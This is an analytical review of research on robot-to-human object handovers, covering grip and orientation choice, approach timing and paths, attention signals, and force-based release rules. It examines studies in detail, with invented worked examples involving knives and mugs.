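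A second program proposes stable grips for the robot and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The robot then works out what share of the predicted contact points the gripper would block, and calculates

score = 0.5 × confidence − 0.5 × share blocked.

Suppose the robot could hold a hammer by the handle with a confidence of 0.8, blocking 70% of the contact points, or by the head with a confidence of 0.5, blocking 10%. With both factors weighted by 0.5, the handle scores 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 and the head scores 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, so the robot grips the head. But this score allows stability to outweigh the receiver's needs. If a handle grip had a confidence of 0.9 and blocked 40% of the points, it would score 0.25 and the robot would choose it over the head.

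The robot then carries the hammer to a point between the receiver's waist and shoulder, chosen to reduce strain on the receiver's arm. Of the orientations its own arm can manage there, the robot picks the one that brings the predicted contact points closest to the receiver's eyes.

Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation, without human participants. They counted a handover as successful if the receiver could see more than half of the area people normally touch and could reach more than half of it. The full method succeeded in 68.5% of cases. Success fell to 63.0% without the penalty for blocked contact points and to 51.1% with a random orientation, so orientation made more difference than grip.

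The penalty helped little with the knife, because when every stable grip is on the handle, the robot will block the handle whatever the score. A blade lying flat on a worktop gives a two-finger gripper very little to close on, and *Intent-Handover* raised or supported its knives so that the robot could pick them up. A robot may therefore be unable to follow the advice to hold a knife by the blade unless someone has first placed the knife so that the gripper can grasp it there.

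Wang and colleagues also point out that shape doesn't reveal everything that matters. A full mug has the same shape as an empty one, but it has to stay upright. The contact map doesn't change with the receiver either. It predicts what people usually do with an object of that shape, but a particular receiver may want to do something else.

### Purpose inferred from a request

*Intent-Handover* starts from the receiver's request. If someone says they want to drill a hole, a vision-language model, which interprets text and images together, identifies the drill and infers that the person will need its handle, which becomes the usage region. Another model predicts how the receiving hand will hold the handle. In tests with 30 people, the system identified the right object and region in 88% of 150 trials. It mostly failed when several objects on the table fitted the request.

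The robot chooses from a list of possible grips in two steps. It discards any grip that is too wide for the gripper or aimed at the usage region. It then picks the remaining grip with the lowest cost:

cost = cosine of the angle between the gripper's direction and the hand's direction − distance between gripper and hand.

The gripper's direction is its direction of approach to the object, and the hand's direction runs from the wrist to the middle finger. The cosine of the angle between these directions is −1 when the gripper and hand approach from opposite sides and +1 when they approach from the same side. Both terms therefore favour keeping the gripper and hand apart.

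Here is how the rule would work for a cook who asks for a knife to chop onions. The numbers are invented, and I assume that all three grips fit the gripper.

| Grip | Angle | Cosine | Distance | Cost in metres | Cost in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the handle | – | – | – | Discarded | Discarded |
| Blade, near the handle | 180° | −1 | 0.12 m | −1.12 | −13 |
| Blade, near the tip | 120° | −0.5 | 0.22 m | −0.72 | −22.5 |

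The robot's choice of grip depends on the unit of distance, because the formula subtracts a length from a pure number. In metres, the distances for different grips on a kitchen tool differ by only a few tenths, so the angle usually determines the choice, and the robot holds the blade near the handle. In centimetres, the same differences are a hundred times larger and outweigh the angle, so the robot holds the blade near the tip.

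*Intent-Handover* gives the formula without a unit. Anyone who builds on it should add an explicit weight, *w*, so that the quantity to minimise is the cosine minus *w* times the distance in metres. In this example the two blade grips tie when *w* is 5, and a larger weight favours the tip. Choosing *w* means deciding how much a worse angle matters compared with a few more centimetres of clearance, which calls for tests with people.

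The formula also measures clearance only from the gripper, not from the blade. Moving the gripper from near the handle to near the tip puts it 10 centimetres further from the cook's fingers but leaves about 10 centimetres more bare edge between them. This grip is harmless with a wooden spoon but may be the wrong choice for a knife.

Another weakness is that the test for the usage region checks only the point where the line of the gripper's approach meets the object. A gripper aimed just beyond the end of the handle would pass, even if its fingers covered part of the handle. A stricter test would check the whole area that the gripper covers, as Wang and colleagues' method does.

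### Whether people felt safer

*Intent-Handover* tested its two constraints by switching them off, separately and together. Thirty people aged 22 to 35 each took part in 20 handovers, five in each condition, with the conditions in random order. They then rated the robot from 1 to 7, and the table gives the reported average ratings.

| Condition | Perceived safety | Comfort | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
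| Both constraints | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| No hand-gripper avoidance | 4.7 | 5.4 | Not reported |
| Usage region ignored | Not reported | Not reported | 5.0 |
| Neither constraint | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

People felt much less safe when the robot ignored where their hand would be. When it ignored only the usage region, they thought it was less competent. Comfort fell significantly only when the robot ignored both, perhaps because people could adjust their reach for one problem but not for both.

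The results don't show whether a badly chosen grip makes a robot seem unsafe or only incompetent, because they include no safety rating for the condition in which the robot ignored only the usage region. Perceived safety was 4.7 when the robot ignored only the hand and 3.9 when it also ignored the usage region. This hints that the grip affects perceived safety, but the study reports no statistical test of the difference, which might disappear when the robot keeps clear of the hand. The researchers probably have the missing rating, since participants answered all the questions after every condition.

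The safety question also covered only contact between the hand and the gripper, which is what hand-gripper avoidance is meant to prevent. Someone who was relaxed about the gripper but nervous about the scissors in it might still have given a high rating.

### Comparing possible grips with the receiver's hand

Even people with the same purpose hold tools differently. A carpenter may hold a hammer near the end of the handle for force or closer to the head for control. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure et al., 2026) presents GENESIS-Handover, a system that considers several possible human grips and checks which one the receiver's hand most resembles.

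The system starts with a photograph of the object and a task, such as "screwdriver, screw". A language model describes several ways to hold the object, and an image generator produces a picture of each. Other software reconstructs the hand and the object in three dimensions, which gives their relative position for each grip. When the robot reaches the person, its camera measures the pose of their hand. The robot compares this hand with the reconstructed hand for each grip by lining up the wrists and adding the squared distances between matching joints. It chooses the grip with the smallest total and turns the object to suit it, adjusting the gripper as the person's hand moves.

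The robot has already picked up the object by then, so the comparison affects only how the robot presents it. AFT-Handover, an older system from the same laboratory, chooses where the robot grips the object.

Scheidemann and colleagues compared the two systems on a four-legged robot with an arm. Twelve people each received a mug, a ladle, a screwdriver, a hammer and a paintbrush from both systems, for 60 handovers per system. To keep the computing time similar, GENESIS-Handover considered only two grips for each object. The researchers then watched videos of the handovers, without knowing which system was in use, and judged how much each person had to adjust the object before using it.

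With GENESIS-Handover, 16 handovers needed no adjustment, compared with 6 with AFT-Handover. GENESIS-Handover also had fewer large adjustments (11 versus 21) and fewer failures (3 versus 5). Ten of the 12 participants thought it showed a better understanding of the task, and eight preferred it overall. Ratings of safety and comfort did not differ significantly. Both systems gripped and moved in the same way, so the better orientation seems to have made these objects easier to use without making people feel noticeably safer. However, 12 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect on how safe people felt.

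The shape of an approaching hand is an imperfect clue to how the person will grip the object. The camera could see the receiver's hand in only 37 of the 85 handovers that Scheidemann and colleagues analysed. Given ten candidate grips, the system picked the one closest to the person's final grip in 75% of the hammer handovers but in none of the mug handovers. In one case, the person's open hand looked ready to wrap round the mug, but they took the handle.

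GENESIS-Handover also sometimes presented the mug with the handle accessible but the opening facing down, and one participant thought this meant the robot did not understand the task. *LLM-Handover* (2025), which uses a language model to work out how to present an object, had the same problem. Its users had to regrasp the mug in 14% of handovers, against 7% with an older method, although they never had to regrasp the screwdriver. If the mug held hot coffee, this mistake could scald someone. Lehotský and colleagues' rule about keeping containers upright would have prevented it, so it makes sense to keep such rules as a check on the newer methods.

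The instructions for GENESIS-Handover's image generator always ask for a right hand, so the robot would offer the mug for a right-handed grasp even to someone with their right arm in a sling. The human evidence has a similar gap, since everyone in Cini and colleagues' experiment used their right hand. Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues designed a method for receivers with limited arm mobility, which adapts the object's position and orientation to the task and to how far the person can move their arm. They also showed different handover methods to 259 people online. I would treat adapting to the receiver's arm mobility as a basic requirement for a robot in a hospital or a care home, where people with limited movement may be the majority of receivers.

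### Turning a blade away when someone comes near

All these methods choose an orientation for the moment of transfer. But a robot may hold a knife for several minutes before anyone asks for it, and whether the blade points at someone depends on where people are standing. In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a caregiving system that keeps a three-dimensional map of the room, the people in it and the robot, including any tool the robot is holding. When a person approaches while the robot is cutting food, the robot turns the blade away and backs off. When the person is far away, or the robot isn't holding a knife, the system doesn't restrict the orientation.

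A language model proposes some of the restrictions for each task, and a controller changes the robot's planned movement as little as possible to satisfy them. In simulated meal preparation, the system found about 92% of the restrictions that human annotators had listed. Wu and colleagues' example for cutting with a knife includes limits that the robot may never break, such as keeping 10 centimetres from any person. The restriction on the blade's direction isn't one of them, which suggests that the robot may relax it when it conflicts with something else.

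Five people aged 20 to 26 tried the cooking task with a real robot and rated it safe. One attributed this to the robot adjusting the knife in response to their movements. For safety reasons, the researchers did not let anyone try the knife task with the restrictions switched off, so these ratings have no baseline.

A rule that always points the blade in one fixed direction works if the designer can keep people out of that direction, but not in an ordinary kitchen. Tracking people also has limits. If a cook is on one side and a child on the other, turning the blade away from one can point it at the other. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the robot satisfied all its restrictions 92% of the time when it cooked near the person it was caring for, and 83% when it cooked with a caregiver present.

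A robot handing a knife to a cook can't move away, because the cook has to come close enough to take it. If the robot has been chopping carrots, turning the blade away isn't enough, because its gripper is still on the handle, which the cook needs to hold. It would have to put the knife down and either pick it up again by the blade or leave it on the worktop for the cook.

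## Choosing when and how to approach

Once the robot is holding the knife by the blade, it has to bring the handle to the cook. It must choose when to start, how fast to move, which path to take, which side to approach from, where to stop, and how to signal that the knife is coming. The hardest choice is probably whether the gripper should follow the cook's hand or go to the same place every time. Following the hand means the cook doesn't have to adapt, but it makes the robot's movements harder to predict.

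### When to start

People tend to wait before handing something to a busy partner. Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu, in *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, filmed eight pairs of people unloading a dish rack. In one round, the receiver also had to match patterns on the dishes to places on a shelf. Over the 96 handovers in that round, the givers paused 79 times, most often after picking up a dish, while holding it close to their body. They paused only three times with the dish held out.

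Huang and colleagues then programmed a robot arm with three timing rules. Under the proactive rule, the robot fetched and held out the next dish as soon as it had handed over the previous one. Under the reactive rule, it waited until the person had put the dish away and was idle. Under the adaptive rule, software used the person's joint positions to estimate what they were doing, and the robot slowed down or paused if they were taking longer than usual with the previous dish. Twenty-four people tried each rule twice, once while only unloading dishes and once while also solving an arithmetic problem attached to each dish. The arm followed the same pre-programmed paths throughout.

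With dishes alone, the choice of rule made no significant difference. With the arithmetic added, the proactive robot finished soonest but received the worst ratings for fluency, intelligence, awareness and patience. One participant found it stressful to feel they had to take the next plate while still working on a problem. The adaptive rule received ratings similar to the reactive rule's and took less time.

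The same robot behaviour affected free and busy receivers differently. The proactive robot ignored what the person was doing, and an observer watching only the robot could not have predicted how people would rate it. But the questionnaire didn't cover safety, and a plate is less dangerous than a knife. A robot that waits with its arm out holds the knife in the cook's workspace, which is a good reason to copy the human givers and wait with the object drawn back.

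### Speed, distance and direction

Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, let 48 people tune a robot's approach themselves. The arm hung from a rail in a laboratory kitchen, started 180 centimetres away and carried one of nine objects, or nothing. Participants set its speed (between 44 and 76 centimetres per second) and its stopping distance with two sliders, and repeated the approach until they felt comfortable. Oechsner and colleagues then fitted straight lines to the choices, using a published score, *d*, for how dangerous each object seems when a robot handles it, from 0 to 100:

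preferred speed = 73.3 − 0.105 × *d* (centimetres per second)

preferred stopping distance = 15.2 + 0.144 × *d* (centimetres, measured roughly from the breastbone)

For three of the objects, the formulas give these values.

| Object | Danger score | Preferred speed | Preferred distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 7.4 | 72.5 cm/s | 16.2 cm |
| Coffee cup | 34.7 | 69.7 cm/s | 20.2 cm |
| Chef's knife | 70.8 | 65.9 cm/s | 25.4 cm |

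People wanted the knife to arrive more slowly and stop further away, but the difference in speed is only about 9%. Oechsner and colleagues cite another experiment suggesting that people notice a change in a robot's speed only when the change reaches 25% to 30%. A robot that followed the formula might therefore slow down for a knife without the cook noticing. The speeds people prefer may differ by more than 9%, since many people chose speeds close to the maximum allowed when the object was harmless.

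The preferred speed for the knife is also more than twice the 25 centimetres per second of the industrial reduced-speed function, so a designer can't use comfort in place of a speed limit. Participants knew that the knife would come handle first along a straight line, had nothing else to do, and pressed a button on the arm instead of taking the knife. Oechsner and colleagues did not test whether the same approach would suit a distracted cook, and they name this as a limitation.

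People aren't always more comfortable with a slower robot. One review describes an assembly experiment in which people preferred a robot moving at 34 centimetres per second to one moving at 18 or 51. Other participants disliked a very slow robot because it kept them waiting.

The evidence on approach direction is mixed. In *On-The-Go Robot-to-Human Handovers with a Mobile Manipulator*, He, Simini and colleagues (2022) sent their robot to a seated person's right-hand side because an earlier study had found that people were most comfortable with an approach from there. But an experiment that Oechsner and colleagues review found that doubling the robot's speed to one metre per second caused more stress, particularly when it came from the side. A robot approaching from the side probably needs to move slowly, especially if the receiver is looking at something else.

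He and colleagues also questioned whether a wheeled robot has to stop to hand over an object. Their robot either stopped beside the person and turned to face them, or rolled past at half speed with its arm held out. The 15 participants rated the moving handover as more predictable and safer, although the result for safety was only just significant (p = 0.049 on a one-sided test). The object was a soft toy, held so loosely that anyone could pull it out. One participant would have preferred the robot to stop if it had been carrying a plate of food. He and colleagues assumed that the receiver was always paying attention, so they did not test the moving handover with someone looking at a phone.

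### Smooth movement

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which a passenger feels when a driver stamps on the brake. A minimum-jerk movement keeps the total squared jerk over the whole movement as small as possible. Calvert, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories*, trace the idea to a 1982 model of how people move their arms. If a movement of length *D* starts and ends at rest and lasts *T* seconds, the distance covered after *t* seconds is

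*D* × (10*s*³ − 15*s*⁴ + 6*s*⁵), where *s* = *t*/*T*.

The gripper's speed rises to a peak halfway and then falls in the same way. A receiver who is used to this pattern knows the gripper is halfway when it starts to slow, and can judge from that where and when it will stop. The receiver can't do this if the gripper moves at constant speed and then halts. Calvert and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people felt safer with human-like motion and could use it to predict where the handover would happen.

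The formula also matters for speed limits, because the peak speed is 1.875 times the average. To carry a knife 60 centimetres without exceeding 25 centimetres per second, the robot needs 1.875 × 60 ÷ 25 = 4.5 seconds. Calvert and colleagues put a typical handover between people at about 1.2 seconds. People seem to notice the wait. Disney's *Fast Handovers with a Robot Character* (2019) found that users preferred a robot with human-level timing.

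Calvert and colleagues tested four paths with 32 people: a straight minimum-jerk movement, two curved versions of it, and part of an ellipse fitted to recordings of human givers. Ratings of safety, predictability and naturalness did not differ significantly, and many participants could not tell the paths apart.

All four movements were smooth, so this result doesn't show that smoothness is unimportant. The robot was also slow, taking four seconds to arrive. On average, participants began to reach between 4.15 and 4.28 seconds after it set off, so most of them seem to have waited for it to stop, in which case the shape of its path couldn't have helped them time their reach. The study also didn't vary how attentive the receivers were, so we can't tell from it whether a distracted receiver would benefit more from one path than another.

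### Legible and predictable paths

Smooth motion helps a receiver who already knows the object is for them, but someone who doesn't know has to work out where the robot is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion, which lets an observer quickly infer the goal, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Its experiments support the claim that the two can conflict.

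They model observers as expecting a robot to reach its goal efficiently. In this simplified example with invented numbers, efficiency means a short path. A robot is carrying a knife across a worktop 60 centimetres deep. The cook's hand is 15 centimetres to the right of the robot's centre line, and a chopping board is 15 centimetres to the left. The robot first moves 20 centimetres forward. The table shows how much longer its total path would be if it then went straight to the hand or the board, compared with going straight there from the start.

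| Path so far | Extra distance if going to the hand | Extra distance if going to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the hand (5 cm to the right) | 0 cm | 3.5 cm |
| Bowed outwards (12 cm to the right) | 1.6 cm | 9.7 cm |
| Bowed far outwards (30 cm to the right) | 16.9 cm | 34.4 cm |

The straight path is the most predictable, but early on it looks almost like a slightly careless route to the board. The bowed path rules out the board sooner, so it is more legible, but it takes a small detour that a cook who had asked for the knife would not expect. The widest path makes little sense for either destination. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that moderate exaggeration made a robot's goal clearer to novice users, but that beyond a certain point they became confused and less confident about what it was doing.

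The better path therefore depends on what the receiver knows. The straight path is probably best for a cook who has just asked for the knife, while a bowed one may help a cook standing next to a colleague who could equally well be the recipient. A person can learn something from either path only by watching the robot.

### Following the hand or keeping to a fixed path

If the robot always moves along the same path, the cook learns after enough handovers where the handle will be and can plan the reach early. This works only while the cook stands in roughly the same place. A robot that follows the cook's hand can still hand things to a cook who has moved along the worktop, but then the robot and the cook are adapting to each other, and neither has a fixed target.

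Käppler and colleagues (2023) compared these approaches in *Optimizing human-robot handovers* with two groups of 20 people. Everyone stood in a set position at a table and took a ceramic cup from a robot arm 40 times, in four runs of ten. For one group, the robot aimed at the person's hand and updated its aim 30 times a second. For the other, it followed the same path every time to a point within comfortable reach. In both groups, the robot started moving when its camera detected a hand.

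After the second run, people whose hand the robot followed rated their safety at 4.0 out of 5 and their trust in the robot at 3.9, compared with 4.7 and 4.6 for the fixed path. The difference in perceived safety lasted until the fourth run (4.3 against 4.9), while the difference in trust was significant only in the second and third runs. The groups did not differ significantly in how fluent or easy they found the handover, or in the time between touching the cup and the robot releasing it.

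Käppler and colleagues think that people trusted the hand-following robot less because they could not predict where it would stop. They also suggest that when a robot delivers the cup to the hand, the receiver waits for it instead of taking it.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment's design favoured the fixed path. The researchers had chosen the fixed point to suit people standing where the participants stood. The hand-following robot also stopped updating its aim 30 centimetres from the hand. At its average speed of 30 centimetres per second, it spent roughly the last second heading for where the hand had been. Some of the lost trust may therefore have come from the robot ceasing to follow the hand at the most delicate moment.

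The ratings also conflict with some of what people did. By the fourth run, the group with the hand-following robot took the cup almost four centimetres earlier along its path than in the first run, which looks like growing confidence. The study compared the groups on five questions after each of four runs and does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The differences in the safety and trust ratings are all in the same direction, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Every participant concentrated fully on the robot, and Käppler and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with people distracted by a second task.

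Biagi, Onfiani and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive vs. Static Robot-to-Human Handover*, tried to keep the benefits of following the hand without the unpredictability. Their robot separates the object's path from its rotation. The object moves along a smooth curve that ends by approaching the front of the palm, with a speed profile that limits jerk. Meanwhile, the gripper turns the object to suit the person's hand and next task, finishing before the last stretch, when the object only moves closer.

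Fourteen right-handed people, 12 of them men, tried this system and a static one that always offered the object in the same position and orientation. Half used the adaptive system first. They received a mug and a smartphone, each to use in three different tasks, while wearing glasses that recorded their blinks. They rated their workload on a standard questionnaire and answered ten questions about trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

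| Measure | Adaptive | Static | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (lower is better) | 36.3 | 44.0 | below 0.01 |
| Blinks per minute | 22.3 | 23.5 | 0.02 |
| "I knew the gripper wouldn't drop the objects" | 3.86 | 2.93 | 0.01 |
| Could rely on the robot to do its tasks | 3.71 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Felt safe | 4.36 | 3.93 | 0.42 |
| Not worried, because the robot moved as expected | 3.57 | 3.21 | 0.33 |

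The reduction in workload is the strongest result. Biagi and colleagues interpret the lower blink rate as a sign of less stress, but the difference is about one blink a minute, and people also blink less when they are watching something closely. Answers to the two questions most relevant here, about feeling safe and about the robot moving as expected, did not differ significantly, but a study with 14 participants could have missed a difference.

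Biagi and colleagues conclude that their design resolves the conflict between adapting to people and being predictable. The experiment can't establish this, because the static system differed from theirs in both position and orientation. The lower workload may have come entirely from presenting the mug the right way round, which a robot could do at the end of a fixed path. They also didn't compare their smooth curve with a cruder way of following the hand, so the study can't show that separating the path from the turning preserves trust. They didn't vary attention either, since participants placed their hand in a set area and waited for the object.

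The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Käppler and colleagues found that changing the destination can make people feel less safe, while Biagi and colleagues found that adapting the whole pose can save people effort. A better test would pair a fixed or changing destination with a fixed or task-specific orientation and run each of the four combinations for at least 20 handovers, because Käppler and colleagues' groups diverged only after the first ten.

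Until someone does this, a sensible default for a receiver who stays in one place is a fixed path with an orientation chosen for the task. If the receiver moves around, the robot could choose a destination once the hand has settled and keep to it unless the hand moves a long way. In either case, the robot should keep watching for collisions until contact. It can stop adjusting its path to follow the hand for the last 30 centimetres, but if it is holding a knife, it must still avoid hitting the hand.

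### One mug, three purposes

Biagi and colleagues' mug tasks show why a robot that follows a fixed path should still vary the object's orientation. In the first task, the receiver was going to drink and needed to take the mug by the handle. In the second, the receiver was going to pass the mug to someone else and had to leave the handle free for that person. In the third, the receiver was loading a dishwasher and took the mug by the bottom to put it in upside down.

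If a robot places a mug's handle in the receiver's palm, the receiver can drink from it easily. If they want to pass the mug on, though, their fingers are where the next person's should go, and if they want to put it in the dishwasher, they are holding the wrong end. The same movement towards the same open hand is therefore helpful in only one of these cases. If the mug is full of hot coffee, having to shift grip is also a hazard.

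For each task, the researchers gave the robot a fixed relationship between hand and object, based on the orientations that people in a preliminary study had preferred. The camera supplied only the position and angle of the hand, and the robot did not work out the purpose itself.

### Getting the receiver's attention

All of this assumes that the receiver has noticed the robot. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) notes that little research on adaptive handovers uses social cues beyond the position of the person's hand. More research has examined the signals the robot can give.

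Ortenzi and colleagues report that a robot can signal that it is offering an object by extending its arm with the object tilted towards the receiver. In work by He and colleagues, the robot kept its arm tucked in while travelling so that extending it would stand out.

The robot's gaze can also help. Moon, Troniak and colleagues (2014), in *Meet me where i'm gazing*, found that human-like gaze improved the timing and perceived quality of handovers from a humanoid robot. In a follow-up, *Impacts of Robot Head Gaze on Robot-to-Human Handovers*, Zheng, Moon and colleagues found that people reached earlier when the robot kept looking at the place where the handover would happen. But a person who is looking elsewhere, such as a cook looking at the onions, won't see where the robot's head is pointing.

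Nukala, Sushma and colleagues (2025), in *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers*, tested signals on people who were looking elsewhere. Twenty-four participants played a typing game on their phones while a wheeled robot brought them a drink. They knew it would come once in each round, but 19 of them failed to notice it when it arrived silently and waited for ten seconds. A distinctive sound on arrival got their attention.

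The robot then brought two cups and indicated which one to take. When it bowed and turned to bring the correct cup closer, 46% of participants took the right one, no better than guessing. When it combined these movements with speech and a picture on its screen, 96% did. Participants found speech good for getting their attention, but they had to remember the instruction until they were ready to act, whereas they could look at the screen when it suited them. Ortenzi and colleagues also cite evidence that speech can make coordination worse when people have to divide their attention between sight and sound.

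Nukala and colleagues had no comparison group of attentive people, so they did not test whether the same movements work better on someone who is watching. Participants also took the cups from a tray, where an unnoticed cup would stay without harming anyone. But a robot that holds out a knife to someone who hasn't noticed it creates a hazard, so it should make a sound and wait for a response before it extends its arm.

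A robot can also get a person's attention by holding on to the object. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (Admoni, Dragan and colleagues, 2014), a robot handed coloured blocks to 32 people, who sorted them into two boxes. As each person took a block, the robot turned its head towards one of the boxes to suggest where the block should go. For half the participants, it let go as its head began to turn. For the others, it held on for about another second, until its head had finished turning.

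The delay made people look at the robot's head for longer, an average of 51 seconds during the session compared with 25 seconds without it. With the delay, 75% of people recognised the head movement as a suggestion, compared with 38% without it. When a block was 70% one colour, the robot always suggested the box of the other colour. With the delay, 63% of people followed this odd suggestion, compared with 19% without it. Even among people who had recognised the suggestion, the delay raised the figure from 33% to 83%, although these percentages come from only 18 people.

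Admoni and colleagues did not compare attentive and inattentive receivers. Everyone was paying attention to the robot's hand, and the delay in releasing the block shifted most people's attention to the robot's head. A few didn't look up and instead concentrated on pulling the block out of the robot's hand. Pulling like this would be dangerous with a knife, so a robot should get the cook's attention before contact rather than rely on a delayed release.

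## Deciding when to let go

When the cook's fingers reach the handle, the robot has to decide whether to open its gripper. Khanna and colleagues recommend that robots aim for the human pace of about half a second from first touch to full release. In that time the robot must use mostly the forces at its wrist to determine whether the cook has a firm grasp.

### How two people share the weight

Grip force is how hard a hand squeezes an object, and load force is how much of the object's weight that hand supports. Suppose a kitchen knife weighs 4 newtons (about 400 grams), and friction at each fingertip can support up to half the force pressing there. A giver holding the knife between two fingers has to press with at least 4 newtons from each side, since 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4. Once the receiver supports 1 newton of the weight, 3 newtons from each side is enough. A giver who can feel the load can therefore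 loosen their grip as the receiver takes more of the weight.

In *A human-inspired controller for robot-human object handovers*, Chan (2012) measured grip force and load force in people giving and receiving objects. According to Ortenzi and colleagues, this line of work found that grip force varies linearly with load force, except when one partner is supporting very little of the weight. Givers also grip harder than they need to, as people do when they pick something up.

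Medina, Duvallet and colleagues report two more findings from Chan's group in *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers*. Givers keep squeezing for a moment after the receiver has taken almost all the weight, which the group interpreted as the giver taking responsibility for the object's safety. Receivers vary how fast they take on the load depending on the object's weight, so the group concluded that the receiver is in charge of the timing.

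Force measurements can't show who feels responsible, but the giver's extra squeeze has a practical use. It keeps the object from falling if the receiver's fingers slip, and the receiver feels only a slight drag. A robot that opens fully as soon as its load reading reaches zero lacks this precaution, and one that opens on a timer doesn't let the receiver control the timing of the release.

Medina and colleagues recorded 25 handovers among three people. The giver's hand sank slightly during the transfer while the receiver's rose, so the giver helped shift the weight. If a robot keeps its arm still, the receiver has to do all the lifting and may not expect to.

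Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2025), in *Impact of Object Weight in Handovers*, recorded five pairs of people making 3,235 handovers of batons weighing 1 to 2 kilograms. Receivers pulled harder on heavier batons, but the pull increased less than the weight did. In the same group's 2023 recordings, receivers also pulled harder when the giver's eyes were closed, apparently because those givers resisted for longer before letting go. People taking objects from a robot that uses only force to time its release may also have to pull harder.

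In both sets of recordings, the receiver was already gripping harder than the giver by the time the weight shifted. Khanna and colleagues infer that a robot can safely assume the receiver's grip is sufficient once the load has shifted, although a human giver would have started letting go earlier. This inference is reasonable for people who pinch a baton between their fingers, as the participants had to. But the load also shifts if the receiver's forearm pushes up under a knife handle without gripping it.

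### Rules that wait for a force

The simplest release rule opens the gripper when the force on the object, in any direction, passes a threshold. This works only if anyone who touches the object is already holding it or is about to. Li and colleagues used this rule with a 1-newton threshold as one of their comparison methods, and the robot often let go almost as soon as a hand touched the object. One participant said it released a bottle of bleach cleanser too quickly to catch.

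A higher threshold prevents some of these false releases but makes people pull harder. *Optimal Interaction Forces for Natural Robot-Human Handover* had users score settings from 0.5 to 20 newtons. At 20 newtons, a cook would have to pull on the knife with a force equal to the weight of two litres of water, and the knife would then come free suddenly.

Other robots wait for the receiver to take the weight. Chan built a controller of this kind for a two-armed research robot, and a user study found it more efficient and intuitive than existing controllers. Its main advantage is that the robot loosens its grip gradually, so the receiver can tighten theirs. Li and colleagues' gripper could not loosen gradually, so it opened once the person's upward force reached 80% of the object's weight, or 0.5 newtons for very light objects.

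This rule works only if the receiver lifts the object and nothing else pushes it up. A 20-gram toothbrush weighs 0.2 newtons, so an accidental fingertip push of 0.5 newtons is more than enough to lift it. Participants complained that the robot let go of a toothbrush and a pill box before they had hold of them. With a 1.5-kilogram object, the receiver has to lift with about 12 newtons while the robot is still supporting it. Some participants had a good grip on a heavy object but didn't lift hard enough to make the robot let go, and eventually gave up.

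Khanna, Björkman and Smith found another problem with light objects. They had 20 people take identical-looking boxes weighing 90 grams, 900 grams and 1.18 kilograms from a robot. Under one of their rules, the robot opened its gripper when its share of the load fell below half. For the lightest box, half the weight was about 0.44 newtons, too little to distinguish from the sensor's noise, so the robot sometimes opened its gripper before anyone had touched the box. Nothing fell, because the gripper had a large base that supported the box even when open.

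In a third approach, the robot waits for a deliberate pull. For vertical handovers this is usually a slight upward pull, and a touch from below can be mistaken for it. For horizontal handovers it is a pull towards the receiver, which is harder to produce by accident. But the receiver has to know to pull and be strong enough to do it.

The same 20 people also tried a rule that required a pull of 4 newtons. The researchers recorded when each rule would have opened the gripper, even when a different one was in control. Each box was handed over about 360 times, and the pull never reached 4 newtons in 92 handovers of the 900-gram box and 85 of the heaviest. The load rule's condition was never met in 10 and 16 handovers, respectively. The pull rule's counts probably overstate how often it would have failed to release the box, because another rule had already opened the gripper and the person had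 no reason to keep pulling.

Despite this, people found the two heavier boxes easier to take with the pull rule than with the load rule, which was usually slower. Safety ratings did not differ significantly between the rules for any box. The researchers suggest this was because the boxes couldn't fall out of the gripper, so the experiment can't show how people would feel about a rule that sometimes made the robot drop things.

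A designer could keep the robot from wrongly holding on forever by adding a time limit, so that the gripper opens after, say, ten seconds even if the person has pulled too weakly. This is fine for a box, but with a knife the robot would let go without having established that anyone had a proper hold.

The next table applies four of these rules to the 4-newton knife, using invented forces.

| What the cook does | Force on the knife | Any force above 1 N | Half the weight (2 N up) | 80% of the weight (3.2 N up) | Pull above 4 N |
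|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumps the handle from below with a knuckle | 1.5 N up | False release | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Pushes up under the handle with a forearm | 3.5 N up | False release | False release | False release | Correct |
| Grasps firmly and lifts gently | 1.5 N up | Correct | False hold | False hold | False hold |
| Grasps firmly and pulls | 5 N towards the cook | Correct | False hold | False hold | Correct |

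Changing the thresholds can't fix every error, because the knuckle and the gentle lift both produce 1.5 newtons upwards.

### Early release, gaze and catching a falling object

People start to let go before the receiver pulls fully on the object, so some researchers have tried early, or "proactive", release in robots. The robot senses the small disturbance that a hand causes as it closes on the object, and lets go before the receiver has to tug. *The Effects of Proactive Release Behaviors During Human-Robot Handovers* (Han and Yanco, 2019) studies this approach. Ortenzi and colleagues report that proactive release makes handovers more fluent than a fixed release rule does, and that people prefer it.

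Early release relies on the receiver to complete the grasp. If the cook's fingers begin to close and then a pan boils over, the robot may already have let go. The robot can also miss a very gentle grasp that barely disturbs the object and keep holding on, although making it respond to a pull as well would limit this error. Human givers can also let go too soon, but they can usually see the receiver's hand and tighten their grip again.

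The robot can also check whether the receiver is paying attention. In *Joint action understanding improves robot-to-human object handover*, Grigore, Eder and colleagues (2013) combined a statistical model of the physical exchange with the direction the receiver's head was facing, which significantly improved the success rate.

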